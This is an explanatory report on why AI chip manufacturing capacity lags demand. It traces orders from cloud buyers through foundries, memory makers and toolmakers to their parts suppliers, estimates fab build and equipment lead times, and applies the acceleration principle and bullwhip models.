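# Why chip-making capacity lags demand: how orders for AI chips reach machine makers and their suppliers

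## Who supplies whom in the making of AI chips?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial-intelligence models. Making one takes several companies. One designs the chip, another manufactures it, and a third usually supplies the memory that sits beside it. The manufacturers depend on machines that only a few companies in the world can make, and those companies buy optics, light sources and vacuum equipment from specialist suppliers.

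When demand for AI chips rises sharply, all of these firms may need to expand before chip output can rise much. They expand at different times because orders reach chip makers first, then machine makers, then parts makers. Each firm then takes time to decide how much to trust the new demand, and more time to build, leaving customers short of chips in the meantime.

The supply chain is easiest to see by tracing one chip backwards, from its users to the suppliers of parts for the machines that make it. This section uses Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) as the example.

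### Buyers and designers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one user of TPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which fill data centres with computers and sell access to them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

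The largest cloud companies buy chips as part of their capital expenditure, which is money spent on things a firm will use for years, such as buildings and machines. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), their capital expenditure was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course to reach $770 billion for the year.

The cloud companies buy from chip designers, most of which own no factory. Nvidia, by far the largest, supplied about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Google was second at about 22%, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei far behind. Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* of concentration along the AI supply chain, gives Nvidia a higher share, 86%. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design many of their chips for their own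 data centres, and a count of open-market sales would leave those out. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August 2026, $89 billion of it from data centres, and Semafor noted that a handful of buyers still dominated the spending.

The supply chain for Google's TPU has an extra link. Google designs the general architecture, then pays Broadcom, another chip designer, to turn it into a physical layout and handle the supply. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom places the manufacturing orders with TSMC.

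### The foundry, the memory maker and the packaging line

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other firms have designed. Its factories, called fabs, make the chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. According to Akimitsu, five firms make about 90% of the world's silicon wafers. One wafer holds dozens of large AI chips, which the manufacturer cuts apart at the end. The work takes place in a cleanroom, a hall where the air is heavily filtered to keep dust from settling on the wafers and ruining them.

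The central step is lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then remove or add material according to the pattern. The fab repeats this layer by layer until the transistors and their wiring are complete.

A fab's capacity is the most it can produce in a given time, usually stated in wafers per month. Utilisation is the share of that capacity in use. In March 2026 the market-research firm IDC (2026) reported that TSMC had raised its capacity target for "3nm" chips to 165,000 wafers a month, and that its 3nm lines were running at full utilisation. ("3nm" names a generation of manufacturing; a smaller number means a newer, finer process.) At full utilisation, a fab can meet new orders only by turning others away, getting more out of its existing machines, or adding machines.

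TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). IDC puts TSMC's share at only 44% for the year, but it measures a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. TrendForce's figure is the better guide to AI chips, though it also covers a good deal of older technology. Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC in making the most advanced chips. Both brought 2nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, according to the analysis firm TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), though these were a laptop processor and a phone processor.

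A TPU also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor to supply it with data fast enough. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung's HBM sales reached $8.7 billion in the third quarter against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The same three firms make 87% of all DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, so HBM competes with everyday products for space in their fabs.

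Advanced packaging turns the processor and memory into a working AI chip by mounting them side by side on a thin base with very dense wiring. TSMC does about 90% of this work, according to Akimitsu's 2025 figures, and calls its version CoWoS. Its CoWoS target, which IDC puts at 125,000 wafers a month, is separate from its target for printing chips. A company can therefore have more processors than it has the capacity to package.

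### The toolmakers and their suppliers

Fabs buy their chip-making machines from companies called toolmakers. The best known is ASML, of the Netherlands, the only seller of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. ASML also leads in the better DUV machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light and still prints most layers of a chip. In DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply?*, Elena Barbarini, who directs equipment research at the consultancy Yole Group, names Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron as the leaders in adding thin films to the wafer and etching them away, and KLA as the leader in inspection and measurement. The Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC are growing quickly, mainly through sales to Chinese fabs.

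The supply chain splits upstream of packaging into one branch for processors and one for memory. Memory makers need much the same equipment as foundries, so SK Hynix and TSMC buy from the same few toolmakers.

The chip-making equipment industry is small compared with the largest cloud companies' spending. Yole put worldwide investment in chip-making equipment at around $130 billion for 2025. The cloud companies' capital expenditure exceeded that in the first three months of 2026 alone, although much of their money goes on buildings and electrical equipment.

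A toolmaker's order backlog is the set of orders it has accepted but not yet filled, and it grows when orders arrive faster than machines ship. How fast the toolmaker can fill them depends partly on its sub-suppliers, the companies that sell it parts and materials. Only a few firms supply each of the main inputs, which include EUV optics, light sources, vacuum modules, radio-frequency power units and precision mechanical systems. Barbarini writes that these firms are often "the pacers for equipment output". Her main example is the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in EUV machines.

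The standard measure of concentration in such markets among competition authorities is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the shares given above, and the others are Akimitsu's own.

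| Tier | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized firms | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, 2025 | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
| AI chips by computing capacity, late 2025 | Nvidia, 65.5% | about 4,800 | 2.1 | Voronoi |
| Foundries, mid-2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,350 | 1.9 | TrendForce |
| HBM, mid-2026 | SK Hynix, 50% | about 3,900 | 2.6 | Counterpoint Research |
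| Advanced packaging, 2025 | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |

Equipment supply is more concentrated than the market shares suggest, because the five toolmakers that hold 70% of the market mostly do not compete for the same orders. A fab that cannot get a lithography machine from ASML cannot make up for it with an extra etching machine from Lam.

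### Why one missing part holds up the rest

The parts of an AI chip go together in fixed proportions. Suppose each finished chip needs one processor, six stacks of memory and one place on the packaging line. If suppliers can provide 100,000 processors, 100,000 places and 480,000 memory stacks in a month, there is only enough memory for 80,000 chips. The other 20,000 processors go into storage, and making more processors would only keep them there longer.

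Money does not solve this quickly. Akimitsu distinguishes two ways a scarce input can hurt the firms that need it, through its price and through its quantity. A rise in the input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. A part worth 1% of a chip's cost could double in price and add only 1% to the total, which an AI company short of computing would hardly notice. But without the part, the chip cannot be made at any price. A buyer who offers more may take parts from a competitor, but the total supply does not grow until someone makes more of them.

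Fabs will not switch to an alternative machine or component until tests have shown that it matches the old one in performance, reliability and defects, according to Barbarini. SK Hynix faced a similar hurdle in 2026 with HBM4, its newest generation of memory. TrendForce found that problems with the memory's data signals had delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, 권 reported. It also found that SK Hynix had switched some of its capacity to ordinary memory in the meantime. A change in Nvidia's production schedule can also affect how much memory its suppliers ship, because HBM4 goes into Nvidia's Rubin chips.

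A shortage of machines takes longer to affect the supply of AI chips than a shortage of memory does. If memory stops arriving, the output of finished AI chips soon falls. If ASML delivered nothing for a year, fabs would keep printing wafers on the machines they already have, provided that spare parts and service kept coming. Output would stay roughly steady instead of growing. When demand is growing fast, that is enough to cause a shortage, though one that is harder to foresee.

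### Derived demand and the three delays

A foundry buys an EUV machine because it expects to sell the chips the machine will print, and it expects to sell them because cloud companies expect to rent out computing. Economists call this derived demand, meaning demand for one thing that exists only because of demand for another. The demand for Zeiss's mirrors is derived through several such steps. Each question a person asks a chatbot adds slightly to it, but no order for mirrors follows until a series of companies has decided that there will be many more such questions and that its present equipment cannot handle them.

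The time all this takes has three parts, and they are easy to confuse:

- The signal delay is the time between a rise in final demand and the arrival of matching orders at a given supplier.
- The decision delay is the time between seeing higher demand and committing money to new capacity.
- The building delay is the time between committing to new capacity and getting output from it.

A bakery shows how the signal, decision and building delays add up. It sells croissants to cafés, and a large office opens nearby. The cafés sell out more often, run down their frozen stock, and raise their orders after three weeks, which is the baker's signal delay. The baker's one oven is already full, but the office might close or its staff might tire of croissants. The baker therefore watches the orders for six weeks before buying a second oven, which is the decision delay. The oven takes ten weeks to arrive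 and start baking, which is the building delay. The extra croissants appear 19 weeks after the office opened.

The company that makes the baker's ovens receives its order in week nine, so its signal delay is nine weeks, made up of the baker's three-week signal delay and the six weeks the baker spent deciding. Each firm's deciding time adds to the next firm's signal delay unless it warns that firm earlier, so the delay grows with every step away from the final customer. The baker's ten-week building delay can also grow. If the oven company has no spare capacity and must enlarge its workshop first, the time it spends deciding and building is added to the baker's wait. In the chip industry, TSMC is in the baker's position and ASML is in the oven maker's. Zeiss, which supplies ASML, does not receive its order until ASML has also decided.

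## How long does it take to build a chip factory and its machines?

A new chip factory, or fab, typically takes two to four years to build and start production, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Builders can put up the fab while toolmakers make its machines, but installation, testing and the first production run can't start until both are ready.

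### Permits, shell and cleanroom

A large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building and its utilities take $4 billion to $6 billion. Semiconductor Digest reported these figures from a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which designs and builds fabs. The outer structure, or shell, encloses a cleanroom of about 40,000 square metres, with room for some 2,000 machines. Each machine needs an average of 50 connections to supplies such as power, gas and water.

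In Taiwan, it takes 19 months on average to get from permits and design to handover, when the builder passes the finished facility to the chip maker, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. Blaschitz put the time at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. Semiconductor Digest describes those two figures as running until wafer production can start, which may be somewhat later than handover, so the comparison with Taiwan is rough.

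VerWey's figures cover more fabs, but only the time from the start of construction to the start of production. In a database of about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, that time averaged 682 days, a little under two years. Between 2010 and 2020, the average was 642 days in Taiwan and 918 in the United States, where construction had become 38% slower since the 1990s.

By these figures, American fabs take about nine months longer to build, compared with 19 months longer by Exyte's. The two estimates probably differ partly because VerWey leaves out the time spent on permits and design. Exyte attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders not working around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Blaschitz also stressed experience, saying that Taiwanese contractors build fabs so often that they can work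 from drawings with half the usual detail. In the last decade VerWey covers, the United States had only 22 new-site projects, compared with 95 in China.

Some delays at American chip plants have causes other than construction. TrendForce recorded a one-year delay at TSMC's Arizona plant, but it linked a delay at Samsung's Texas plant to subsidies that had not arrived. The Samsung delay is closer to a decision delay than a construction delay.

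The pace of construction in Taiwan matters more for AI chips because over 90% of TSMC's capacity is there, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC and Samsung also often expand existing fabs, which can be quicker because some of the building is already there. VerWey's count excludes these expansions.

### Ordering the machines

A machine's lead time is the time between ordering it and receiving it. Chip makers normally start talks with a toolmaker six to 12 months before they want a machine, and the machine arrives three to six months after the order, according to 권 (2026), *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다*, in the Korean electronics newspaper ETNews. With lead times that short, a company could start building a fab, wait a year to order the machines, and still receive them before the cleanroom was ready.

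Lead times grow when orders exceed output. A toolmaker's lead time is roughly its backlog divided by its monthly output. Suppose a toolmaker ships ten machines a month and has 60 on order, so the wait is six months. New orders then rise from ten a month to 15, while output stays at ten. The backlog grows by five machines a month and reaches 120 after a year, so a 50% rise in orders has doubled the wait to 12 months. If the toolmaker then raised its output by 30%, to 13 a month, the wait would drop to about nine months at first, but the backlog would still grow by two machines a month.

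By mid-2026, customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's 2027 capacity for low-NA EUV machines, the standard type, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026). ASML planned to expand that capacity by roughly 30% and was exploring another 30% for 2028. It had similar plans for immersion machines, the more advanced kind of DUV machine. Toolmakers therefore need time to expand too, and their expansion depends on parts suppliers whose lead times had also doubled, in some cases to as much as 40 months, according to 권's *반도체 장비 부품 납기 2배로…최대 40개월도 걸려* (2026).

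### How lead times changed by late 2026

In an earlier shortage, lead times for machines rose from an average of three months before the COVID-19 pandemic to 18 months in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Equipment Shortage to Continue for a While*. They were growing again by the spring of 2025, when the industry association SEMI (2025) surveyed companies along the supply chain. Most of those that answered the question on equipment reported lead times of 31 weeks or longer. Just over half said lead times had risen since the previous quarter, up from 26% a year earlier, though fewer than 40 companies answered.

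Lead times rose more sharply in 2026. In July, ETNews reported that lead times for major machines from the five largest toolmakers had grown to between 1.5 and 2 times their earlier length, and TrendForce repeated the finding in August. Deep News' *Lead Times for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Double as Orders Surge* gives the same range. A machine that normally took six months could now take more than a year. One Korean supplier to TSMC and Micron saw lead times for some of its machines grow from three or four months to between six and eight. Even toolmakers that had expanded in advance were running at full capacity, according to an industry source.

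Lead times vary widely around the average, depending on the type of machine. TrendForce, citing the Chinese news site ijiwei, put them at 12 months for etching and thin-film machines, double the earlier figure, and more than 18 months for high-end packaging and testing equipment. Chinese toolmakers were only slightly faster, with AMEC needing about nine months for an etching machine and Piotech about ten for a thin-film one. In *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, 김 (2026) reported in August that second-hand machines were becoming scarce too.

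권 wrote that by early November lead times had more than doubled from normal, with some machines taking over two years. The five largest toolmakers were completing contracts for delivery in 2028, and some had begun to discuss orders for 2029. Later that month, *AI발 장비 수급난, 반도체 이어 기판 제조 현장까지 덮쳤다* (권, 2026) put the longest deliveries at three years or more. However, it refers back to the early-November article, in which contracts ran three years ahead and the longest lead time was two years or more, so two years is the safer figure for the slowest machines.

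A contract signed in 2026 for a machine in 2029 may reflect when the buyer will have somewhere to put it, rather than a three-year queue for the machine. Samsung and SK Hynix both have new fabs due in 2028 and 2029, according to *New Fabs Line Up One After Another* (Choi, 2026). *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported that both companies were already considering earlier orders in July. Most of these reports rely on unnamed industry sources, so they are better evidence that lead times had roughly doubled than of the exact wait for any one machine.

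### From delivery to the first chips

After a machine reaches the fab, engineers have to reassemble, connect and calibrate it before it can make chips. VerWey cites ASML's description of one EUV machine travelling in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

Engineers then have to qualify the fab, which means proving that the whole process yields good chips. They run test wafers, measure the defects, adjust the machines and try again. This is slow because an advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps and spends roughly three months in the fab. Engineers can test short sequences of steps in less time, but a fault that shows up only in a finished chip may take three months to find and another three to confirm that the fix worked.

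TSMC's plans for Arizona suggest how long this stage can last. If its third fab there is ready and equipped in the second half of 2027, trial production could begin in 2028 and volume production in 2029, according to 3DTested's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. Volume production would then start between one and two years after the machines are in place. TSMC has to transfer the process from Taiwan. Its Taiwanese engineers would probably need less time to repeat a process next to a fab that already runs it.

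### A schedule from board approval to first chips

Suppose a foundry's board approves a new fab in Taiwan on 1 January 2027, for a process the company already runs elsewhere. The 19 months for the building is Exyte's average, and the 12 months for machines is TrendForce's figure for etching and thin-film equipment. The other durations are round assumptions, and somewhat optimistic if experience in Arizona is a guide.

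| Step | Length | Start | End | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits, design, shell and cleanroom | 19 months | January 2027 | August 2028 | Board approval |
| Ordering and delivery of machines | 12 months | August 2027 at the latest | August 2028 | Board approval |
| Installation | 4 months | August 2028 | December 2028 | Cleanroom and machines |
| Qualification | 6 months | December 2028 | June 2029 | Installation |
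| First production wafers | 3 months | June 2029 | September 2029 | Qualification |
| Packaging and final tests | 1 month | September 2029 | October 2029 | Finished wafers |

The first chips ship 33 months after approval. The foundry has seven months to spare in ordering the machines and can wait until August 2027 without delaying anything. The last four steps take 14 months and have to run one after another.

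The whole schedule reduces to a short formula. Let B be the number of months from approval until the cleanroom is ready, and M the number until the last essential machine arrives. The time to the first chips is then:

max(B, M) + 14 months

Shortening the smaller of B and M saves no time, so the same measure can help one project a great deal and another not at all. The next table shows this for two cases, with the slowest essential machine taking 12 months in one and 24 in the other. Where the shell already stands, we assume that fitting out the cleanroom takes eight months.

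| Plan | Slowest machine takes 12 months | Slowest machine takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| New building, machines ordered at approval | 33 months (October 2029) | 38 months (March 2030) |
| New building, machines ordered when the cleanroom is ready | 45 months (October 2030) | 57 months (October 2031) |
| New building, machines ordered a year before approval | 33 months (October 2029) | 33 months (October 2029) |
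| Shell already stands, machines ordered at approval | 26 months (March 2029) | 38 months (March 2030) |
| Shell already stands, machines ordered a year before approval | 22 months (November 2028) | 26 months (March 2029) |

Having a shell already built saves seven months if the machines take 12 months to arrive. If they take 24 months, it saves nothing unless the foundry also orders early, because the empty cleanroom waits longer for them. Doing both saves a year. The slowest plan is to order machines only when the cleanroom is ready, which adds 12 to 19 months. Equipment accounts for over 80% of a fab's total cost, according to Exyte, so a cautious company might still be tempted to wait and build only the cheaper shell in advance.

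In the United States, the building would take 38 months to construct, if Exyte's figure runs until handover as the Taiwanese one does. The first chips would then ship after 52 months, in May 2031. Even a machine with a two-year lead time would arrive more than a year before the cleanroom was ready, so long lead times matter more in Taiwan, where construction is faster.

Real projects provide a partial check on the example, which allows 29 months from approval to the first production wafers, including permits. TSMC's plan for its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, was slower, at about 32 months without counting permits and design. TSMC began construction in April 2022 and planned to start mass production at the end of 2024, according to 元山, writing for Mizuho Bank. The example is closer to VerWey's average for the largest Taiwanese fabs, 731 days from the start of construction to production, and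 would match it if permits and design took about five months. That average covers only a handful of fabs.

The example also leaves out the slow increase in output after the first shipment. A fab with 2,000 machines installs them in stages, so its first chips may come from a small part of the cleanroom while crews are still fitting out the rest. Full output can come a year or more later.

### Packaging lines and data centres

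Data centres take less time to build. In early 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a large part of Google's $180 billion in spending for the year would go on deposits for power turbines due in 2028 and 2029. Another part, he said, would go on building data centres for 2027. This suggests that the building takes about a year and some of the power equipment takes two to three. Patel added that the other large cloud companies were spending in the same way, and that some data centres were running late.

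A data centre is easier to build than a chip factory because it does not manufacture anything. It needs power, cooling and network connections, but not months of test production. Its builders can also open it one hall at a time, filling each with computers as they arrive.

Packaging is also normally quicker to expand than wafer production. The wiring that joins a processor to its memory is much coarser than the wiring inside the processor, so a packaging line needs fewer steps and no EUV machines. Packaging equipment takes 18 months to arrive and another four to install and qualify, so a new line in an existing building would take 22 months.

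These differences shift the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole chain. Suppose demand for AI computing jumps to 200 units. Data centres have room for 100, packaging lines can handle 120, and fabs can print enough processors for 150. All three start expanding to 200 on the same day. Data centres take 12 months, packaging lines 22 and fabs 33.

| Months after the start | Data centres | Packaging | Fabs | Computing in use | Bottleneck |
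|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 100 | Data centres |
| 12 to 22 | 200 | 120 | 150 | 120 | Packaging |
| 22 to 33 | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 | Fabs |
| After 33 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | None |

Fabs had the most spare capacity at the start but became the last bottleneck because they took the longest to expand. In the first year, data centres were in short supply, and fabs might have seemed to have plenty of room. If the foundry had waited until its lines were full before approving a new fab, that fab would have started 22 months later and the shortage would have lasted until month 55.

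Patel expects ASML to be the tightest limit on AI computing by 2030, which fits this pattern. But the order of the stages can change when lead times do. By August 2026, packaging equipment was taking longer to arrive than etching machines. The shortage had also reached makers of substrates, the small circuit boards on which packaged chips sit. Some of the machines they ordered took more than two years to arrive, nearly five times as long as normal, 권 reported in November. A substrate maker that ordered such a machine in January 2027 would receive it in 2029, at about the time a foundry that already had a building shell and waited 12 months for its machines could be shipping its first new chips.

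## Why do orders for machines come late and then rise faster than chip demand?

A fab can often meet rising demand for months before it needs to order any machines, so toolmakers see a boom late. When the orders come, they grow by a much larger percentage than chip sales have. Both things would happen even if nobody exaggerated forecasts, every firm knew what its customers were selling, and firms ordered machines as soon as they expected to need them. In practice, distorted forecasts and reluctance to invest add to the delay.

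### What a fab uses up before it orders machines

When sales rise, a chip designer usually draws on its stock before ordering more chips. Suppose a designer sells 100 chips a month and keeps 300, or three months' sales, in its warehouse. Sales then rise to 115 a month. If the designer keeps buying 100 a month from its foundry, its stock shrinks by 15 a month, leaving 120 chips after a year. The foundry may know that sales have risen, but it has had no extra chips to make that year.

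Eventually the designer will want to hold three months of stock again, which is 345 chips at the new sales rate. To buy the 225 it lacks over the following year, it has to order about 19 chips a month on top of the 115 it sells. Orders to the foundry therefore rise from 100 to 134 a month, an increase of 34%, although sales rose by only 15%. They fall back to 115 once the designer has rebuilt its stock.

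The foundry can meet extra orders from idle capacity if it has any. A fab running at 85% of capacity, with demand growing 15% a year, fills up after about 14 months. How long it can safely wait before ordering machines depends on their lead time. Ignoring installation time, it can wait eight months if machines take six months to arrive, and two months if they take 12. If they take 24 months, it should have ordered ten months before demand took off, because machines ordered in response to the boom will arrive after the spare capacity runs out.

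A full fab can still make more of one product by making less of another. When memory makers switch lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, HBM output rises without new machines, but phone and laptop makers get less memory. Memory makers can therefore put off ordering machines until they lack the capacity to meet demand for all their products combined. TSMC's 3nm lines were already full, so making more AI chips there largely meant making fewer other chips.

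### The acceleration principle

Once these reserves are gone, orders for machines depend on how fast chip demand is growing as well as on its level. Economists call this the acceleration principle, and an early statement of it is Clark (1917), *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand*. For a fab, the rule is:

machines to order = machines that wear out + machines needed at delivery − machines installed or on order

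If the answer is negative, the fab orders nothing. The fab counts machines on order as if they had arrived, because otherwise it would order the same machine again every time a delivery ran late.

Suppose a foundry has 100 machines, all busy, and five wear out each year. If it expects demand to grow 5%, it orders five machines for growth and five as replacements, or ten in all. If it expects 15% growth, it orders 15 for growth and five as replacements, or 20 in all. The second order is twice the first, although the chip demand it has to meet is less than 10% higher.

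The effect is stronger for machines that last longer. If the machines wore out faster, so that 20 of the 100 needed replacing each year, the same change in growth would raise orders by 40%, from 25 to 35. Growth would matter less because replacements would make up more of the orders.

Now suppose that 15 of the 100 machines are idle when 15% growth begins. The foundry needs 85 machines at the start and about 98 a year later, so it already has enough. Even if it replaces every machine that wears out, it orders only five. (Applied strictly, the rule gives three, because the foundry could leave a couple of worn-out machines unreplaced.) In the second year, the number it needs rises from 98 to 112, and it orders 12 machines for growth and five as replacements. Chip demand grows 15% in both years, but the toolmaker's orders stay flat in the first year and more than triple in the second.

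### The same rule one step further up

The toolmaker needs equipment too. Suppose it has 100 workstations, 5% of which wear out each year, and needs ten for every machine it makes in a year. While chip demand grows 5% a year, so do machine orders, and the toolmaker buys ten workstations a year.

Chip demand then starts growing 15% a year. The foundry orders 20 machines in the first year and, if the boom lasts, will order 23 in the second. To build 23 machines in the second year, the toolmaker needs 230 workstations. It has 100 and will soon lose five, so it orders 135. The table compares this with steady growth and with a boom that ends after a year.

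| Chip demand | Order for | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5% every year | Machines | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| | Workstations | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Grows 15% every year | Machines | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| | Workstations | 135 | 46 | 53 |
| Grows 15% in year 1, then 5% | Machines | 20 | 11.5 | 12 |
| | Workstations | 135 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, chip demand keeps growing, but only at its earlier rate of 5%. Machine orders drop by over 40%, and the toolmaker buys no workstations until year 8, when wear and growth have used up the surplus. Even if the boom continues, the workstation maker's orders fall by two thirds in the second year because the toolmaker has caught up.

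Real toolmakers would try to avoid ordering 135 workstations, more than 13 times the usual number. They can work overtime, or let the backlog grow and work through it over several years. A toolmaker that knew the boom would last one year would hardly expand, and its customers would wait longer for their machines. Some of the growth in lead times during a boom can therefore be a sensible response to a temporary rise in orders.

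### Evidence from machine tools

The acceleration principle fits the history of American machine tool makers quite well. Machine tools are powered machines for cutting and forming metal. *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (Anderson, Fine and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a customer with steady sales that replaces 10% of its machines each year. If its sales rise by a lasting 5%, it orders 15% instead, so the toolmaker's orders rise by 50%, ten times as much as the customer's sales. In the paper's figures for the 1970s to the early 1990s, American GDP usually changed by 2% or 3% a year, while orders for machine tools could change by more than 50%.

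Machine-tool orders also came late. Anderson and colleagues report that manufacturers stopped buying machines as soon as they expected a recession and began again only when the recovery was well established, so machine-tool makers had shorter booms and longer slumps than their customers. Anderson and colleagues attribute the late restart to caution, but they do not separate this from idle capacity, which would also delay orders because a factory coming out of a recession already has unused machines.

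They also built a simulation with one manufacturer and one machine maker, using nearly the same order rule as above. When they fed in American industrial production from 1960 to 1992, simulated machine orders swung about as much from year to year as real ones had. They then tried a single 8% rise in the manufacturer's sales. The machine maker, whose capacity depended on skilled workers, took about 20 months to hire enough of them to begin reducing its backlog.

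In the simulation, the restocking described earlier affected orders, at its peak, only about a quarter as much as the acceleration principle did. The ratio depends on how much stock firms keep, and the simulated manufacturer kept two to three months' worth. But the result suggests that toolmakers should worry more about how fast their customers' output is growing than about how much stock those customers hold.

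The size of the swings depended heavily on how the manufacturer forecast its sales. It used an average of past sales that gave more weight to recent months. When Anderson and colleagues doubled this average's time horizon from 18 months to 36, machine orders became much steadier, whereas the same change in the machine maker's forecasts made no difference to its orders. With the longer average, though, a lasting rise in sales takes longer to show up in machine orders, a drawback the paper does not dwell on. Eighteen months after such a rise, the shorter average reflects 63% of it and the longer one only 39%.

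### When demand has momentum

The acceleration principle applies to things that last, such as machines. Many sub-suppliers sell parts and materials that toolmakers use up, and orders for these can also swing more widely than final demand. Orders tend to swing more widely the further a firm is from the final buyer, which is called the bullwhip effect. *The Bullwhip* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen among firms that make no mistakes.

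Leng and colleagues extend the model in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982), which covers the whole American economy and in which new productive capital takes more than one period to construct. Economists call this delay time-to-build, a term that comes from the 1982 paper. Leng and colleagues give each link between two industries its own delay. A buyer must commit to each input a fixed number of periods before using it and cannot change the quantity afterwards.

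The delays add up along the chain. If a part takes one quarter to become a component and the component takes two quarters to become a finished product, the part maker has to decide now how much to produce for customers three quarters from now. More generally, a supplier whose output takes *d* quarters to reach the final buyer responds today to the demand it expects *d* quarters ahead. What matters is therefore how demand will develop after the first rise, and the model has two patterns:

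- A fading rise is largest at the start and shrinks by a constant percentage each quarter.
- A rise with momentum keeps growing for a while before it shrinks. Fashions and the gradual adoption of a new product can behave like this.

Suppose a fading rise keeps 80% of its size from one quarter to the next, after a small discount for waiting. A supplier *d* quarters away then responds by 0.8^d for every unit by which final demand has risen. If the rise has momentum, the response is (1 + *d*) × 0.8^d. The 0.8 is close to the figure for American manufacturing, where Leng and colleagues estimate that 83% of a rise remains after a quarter and use a discount factor of 0.98, which multiply to 0.81.

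| Quarters from the final buyer | Response to a fading rise | Response to a rise with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

A supplier one year away barely reacts to the tail of a fading rise, but reacts twice as strongly as the final seller to a rise with momentum. Beyond about a year the response weakens, because even a rise with momentum will have passed its peak by the time the output is ready. If the rise lasts longer, at 93% a quarter instead of 80%, the peak comes after about three years, closer to the time it takes to build a fab.

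In this model, suppliers far up the chain respond at once because they see future demand as clearly as anyone. The model explains why their orders swing so much, but not why the orders come late. To explain the delay, a model would have to assume that these suppliers can't see the demand or doubt it.

### How well the model fits American industry

Leng and colleagues tested the model on Federal Reserve data for 114 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 2019. They picked 25 that sell mainly to consumers, including cars, clothing, soft drinks and medicines, and traced an average of 16 suppliers for each. They estimated the delays from the ratio of each supplier's unfilled orders to its deliveries.

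Output growth was about six percentage points more volatile in the quarter of suppliers furthest from the consumer than in the nearest quarter. This could have many causes, such as the commodity markets that some distant suppliers sell into, although the pattern held when four mining and oil industries were excluded.

A better test is whether the pattern depends on momentum. Leng and colleagues split the 25 industries in half by how much momentum their output had shown, then tracked what happened after an unexpected rise. In the half with more momentum, the industry's own output peaked in the third quarter at 1.6 times the initial rise. The immediate response was larger among its nearest suppliers, larger again among those in the middle of the chain, and smaller among the most distant. In the other half, this pattern was weak or absent.

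The industries were split by momentum, so part of the difference in their own output follows from how they were grouped. The difference among their suppliers is the strongest evidence for the model because the grouping did not build it in. Full factories, growing backlogs and restocking can also produce late, large responses upstream, but there is no obvious reason they would do so mainly where demand has momentum. They may still operate alongside the model's mechanism.

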